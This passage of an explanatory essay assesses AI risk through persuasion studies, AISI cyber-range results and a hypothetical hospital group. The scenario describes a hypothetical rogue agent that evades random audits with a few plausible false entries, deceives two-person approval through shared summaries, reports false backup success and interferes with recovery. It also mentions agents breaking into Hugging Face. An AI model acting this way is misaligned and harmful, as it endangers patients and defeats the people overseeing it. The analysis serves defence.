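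Most of the effect on opinions faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September, five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months. This fading matters a lot for political campaigns but less for security, because an administrator who is persuaded for ten minutes can grant access that lasts for years.

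Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not greatly outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. This study did not test that. Its participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, they risked at most £1, and nobody asked them to break a rule or hand over a password. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that a stranger's advantage may disappear against someone the listener already trusts. For example, a nurse might reasonably believe a colleague of ten years over a stranger who sends many well-written messages.

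### What the simulated network attacks show

AISI has tested another disputed step, whether AI can break into networks by itself. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes "The Last Ones", a simulated company network on which a complete attack takes 32 steps and, AISI estimated, would take human experts about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version had succeeded in six of ten attempts, and had also completed an attack on a second network in three of ten. Both networks were small and undefended, and the models started with access to them.

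AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder network that it expected no model released in 2026 to solve, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The network had stronger security, and its builders had not planted a route for the model to find. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 out of 11 runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in 12 out of 12, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

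Twelve successes in a row do not mean that the model would always succeed, because a model that succeeds 78 per cent of the time would still have about a 5 per cent chance of achieving that (0.78^12 = 0.05). But the progress since April is striking, and so is the fall in price. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways the test was easier than a real attack. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. Automatic protection was running, but no human or AI security team responded to alarms. One of the usual Windows defences was off for technical reasons. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. A setup mistake gave the models more access to internal services at the start than AISI had intended, although they had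 no passwords.

Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British corporate networks by themselves. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

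A security team would have had most of a day to notice the median run. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a separate set of tests from June, found that agents at the time set off decoys and left warning signs on defended networks. Newer models may be harder to detect, but Zero Energy provides little evidence of this because nobody was watching for them.

A model can fail the test and still do harm. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, yet it was one of the two models that OpenAI was testing when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Real attackers also often need much less skill than the test requires. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* reports that the NCSC has recorded several intrusions since September in which attackers used autonomous AI tools. The tools quickly found old, simple weaknesses, such as easily guessed passwords, and did not use newly discovered flaws.

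### A regional hospital group

To see what greater intelligence would add, suppose five hospitals share one electronic record system that covers a million patients. Staff and software make 200,000 entries in it a day. An AI agent sorts referrals, drafts notes for doctors to approve and helps the IT department maintain software. Its account is allowed to open up to 500 records a day.

A "thousand times smarter" version of this agent could work 1,000 times as fast, run as 1,000 copies or reason better. If it began to act against the hospitals' wishes, these changes would have different effects:

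| | 1,000 times the speed | 1,000 times the copies | Better reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading records | No gain while the daily limit holds | Large gain if every copy has its own account | May infer private facts from permitted records, or find a way past the limit |
| Changing records | Many false entries, which are easier to notice | False entries in all five hospitals at once | A few plausible and harmful entries |
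| Deciding on care | More recommendations than doctors can review | Several "second opinions" from one model | More convincing recommendations |
| Restoring the service | Damage spreads before staff can meet | The attack resumes as staff repair each system | May plan around the recovery procedure |

Permissions matter more than speed in determining how many records an agent can read. At one record a minute, with no daily limit, the agent would need almost two years to read a million records. At 1,000 times that speed, it would need less than 17 hours. With the limit of 500 records a day, it would need 2,000 days at either speed. A thousand copies sharing one account would also need 2,000 days, but with separate accounts they would need only two days.

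For changing records, better reasoning is the greatest danger. Suppose staff check a random 1 per cent of each day's entries. If the agent makes 1,000 false entries in a day, the checks are almost certain to include at least one. If it makes only 20, the chance is:

1 − 0.99^20 = 0.18

Even then, the person checking would have to recognise that the entry was false. People would probably notice a fast but clumsy agent, but a careful one could do serious harm with very few changes.

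Doctors can review only so many recommendations a day, which limits how much a faster AI could affect decisions, though a longer queue would tempt managers to drop the review. Doctors may also stop checking an AI whose reasoning is good enough that it is usually right. Such an AI could defend a harmful recommendation with more factual claims than they have time to check. In the persuasion experiments, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation.

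During recovery from an attack, an agent working at 1,000 times human speed could do six hours of expert work in 22 seconds, before the duty manager had answered the phone. But copying a large backup or replacing a damaged computer would still take just as long. Many copies of the agent could keep attacking while staff restored one hospital after another. If the recovery plan was stored on the network, a system that reasoned better might read it and interfere with the backups first.

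### What the safeguards would still protect

The hospitals can't limit the intelligence of an attacker's AI, but they can limit what their own systems allow. Limited permissions are the strongest defence against speed and large numbers of copies. If the record system accepts only drafts from the agent, it will refuse every attempt to change a record, however many there are. This protection depends on the software that enforces the permissions, so the agent must not maintain that software. It also depends on the help desk, where someone could be persuaded to give the agent's account temporary extra access.

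Separate approval requires two people to agree before anyone can take a dangerous step, such as deleting records or widening an account's permissions. If an AI had a 30 per cent chance of deceiving either person, its chance of deceiving both would be 9 per cent if they judged independently, but could be close to 30 per cent if both relied on the same summary written by the AI. Luuk therefore recommends independent identity checks and approval through a separate channel, so that no single conversation can give access to everything. People can't approve every ordinary entry this way. Even with one reviewer per entry, checking 200,000 entries a day at 30 seconds each would take about 1,670 hours, the daily work of more than 200 full-time staff.

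An AI cannot alter an offline backup through the network, however intelligent it is, because staff keep the disk disconnected. But the backup includes any false entries that were already in the records. Staff also have to reconnect the disk to restore the records, and the computers they use may still be compromised. If the AI maintains the backup software, a message that last night's copy succeeded is weak evidence that it did. Hospitals would do better to restore a sample regularly on separate computers and compare it with information from patients, pharmacies and paper files.

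Paper procedures protect today's care because a nurse can give a drug from a paper chart that an AI can't edit from inside the network. But paper does not replace ten years of medical history, and the first charts may be based on drug and allergy lists that the record system printed before staff disconnected it, so they could contain changes the AI had already made. Staff also need regular practice, and the group has to keep employing enough people to do the work by hand. Someone must also decide to switch to paper, and a manager may wait too long if the same AI controls the screen and makes everything look normal.

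The NCSC recommends similar measures, including tested backups, practised responses and plans for isolating damaged systems while critical services continue. These measures protect hospitals best in combination, because an AI that had deceived an administrator would still not have altered the backups on disconnected disks. Much of that protection is lost if one AI agent maintains the permissions, the approval screens and the backup software. A second AI from another company could check the first, but people would still have to test both against something neither controls.

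### Disruption, lasting control and control of society

There is good evidence that AI can contribute to temporary disruption. Engadget reports that some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and pensions, were down for days after an AI-powered hack. The ransomware attacks on Change Healthcare and Synnovis showed how much an outage can harm patients, even without superintelligence.

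Keeping control of one service is harder. The criminals who stopped Change Healthcare and Synnovis did not go on to run them. An AI that seized our hospital group would have to keep control while staff, suppliers and the police tried to remove it. They could disconnect the network, send patients elsewhere and rebuild the system on new computers, even if this took months and people died as a result. Zero Energy did not test this, because nobody tried to expel the model and the task was complete once it had administrative control.

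An AI could keep control for longer if nobody noticed, or if the hospitals no longer employed enough people to work without it. The second could happen without an attack. People would then have lost control of one service, but the AI would still not control other hospitals, the courts or the government.

To control society, an AI would need power over many separate institutions, including electricity suppliers, armed forces and chipmakers, or enough cooperation from the people who run them. Noahpinion bets that today's AI could defeat humanity if it also had three things: permanent autonomy with long-term memory, highly capable robots and a fully automated supply chain for building AI. The essay says this might be wrong, and suggests people could stay in control by withholding at least one of the three. An AI without robots or its own factories would depend on people to repair power stations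 and replace worn-out chips.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky would answer that a superintelligent AI could pay, deceive or persuade people to do such work until it no longer needed them. That is possible, but tens of thousands of people would have to keep cooperating for years, and many of them could notice what they were helping. AI has solved a simulated network in 15 hours and raised a donation by 15 pence more than a canvasser did, but neither result shows that it could sustain cooperation on that scale. People might also cooperate knowingly if AI ran hospitals and power stations better than they could. In that case, better locks and passwords would not prevent the loss of control.
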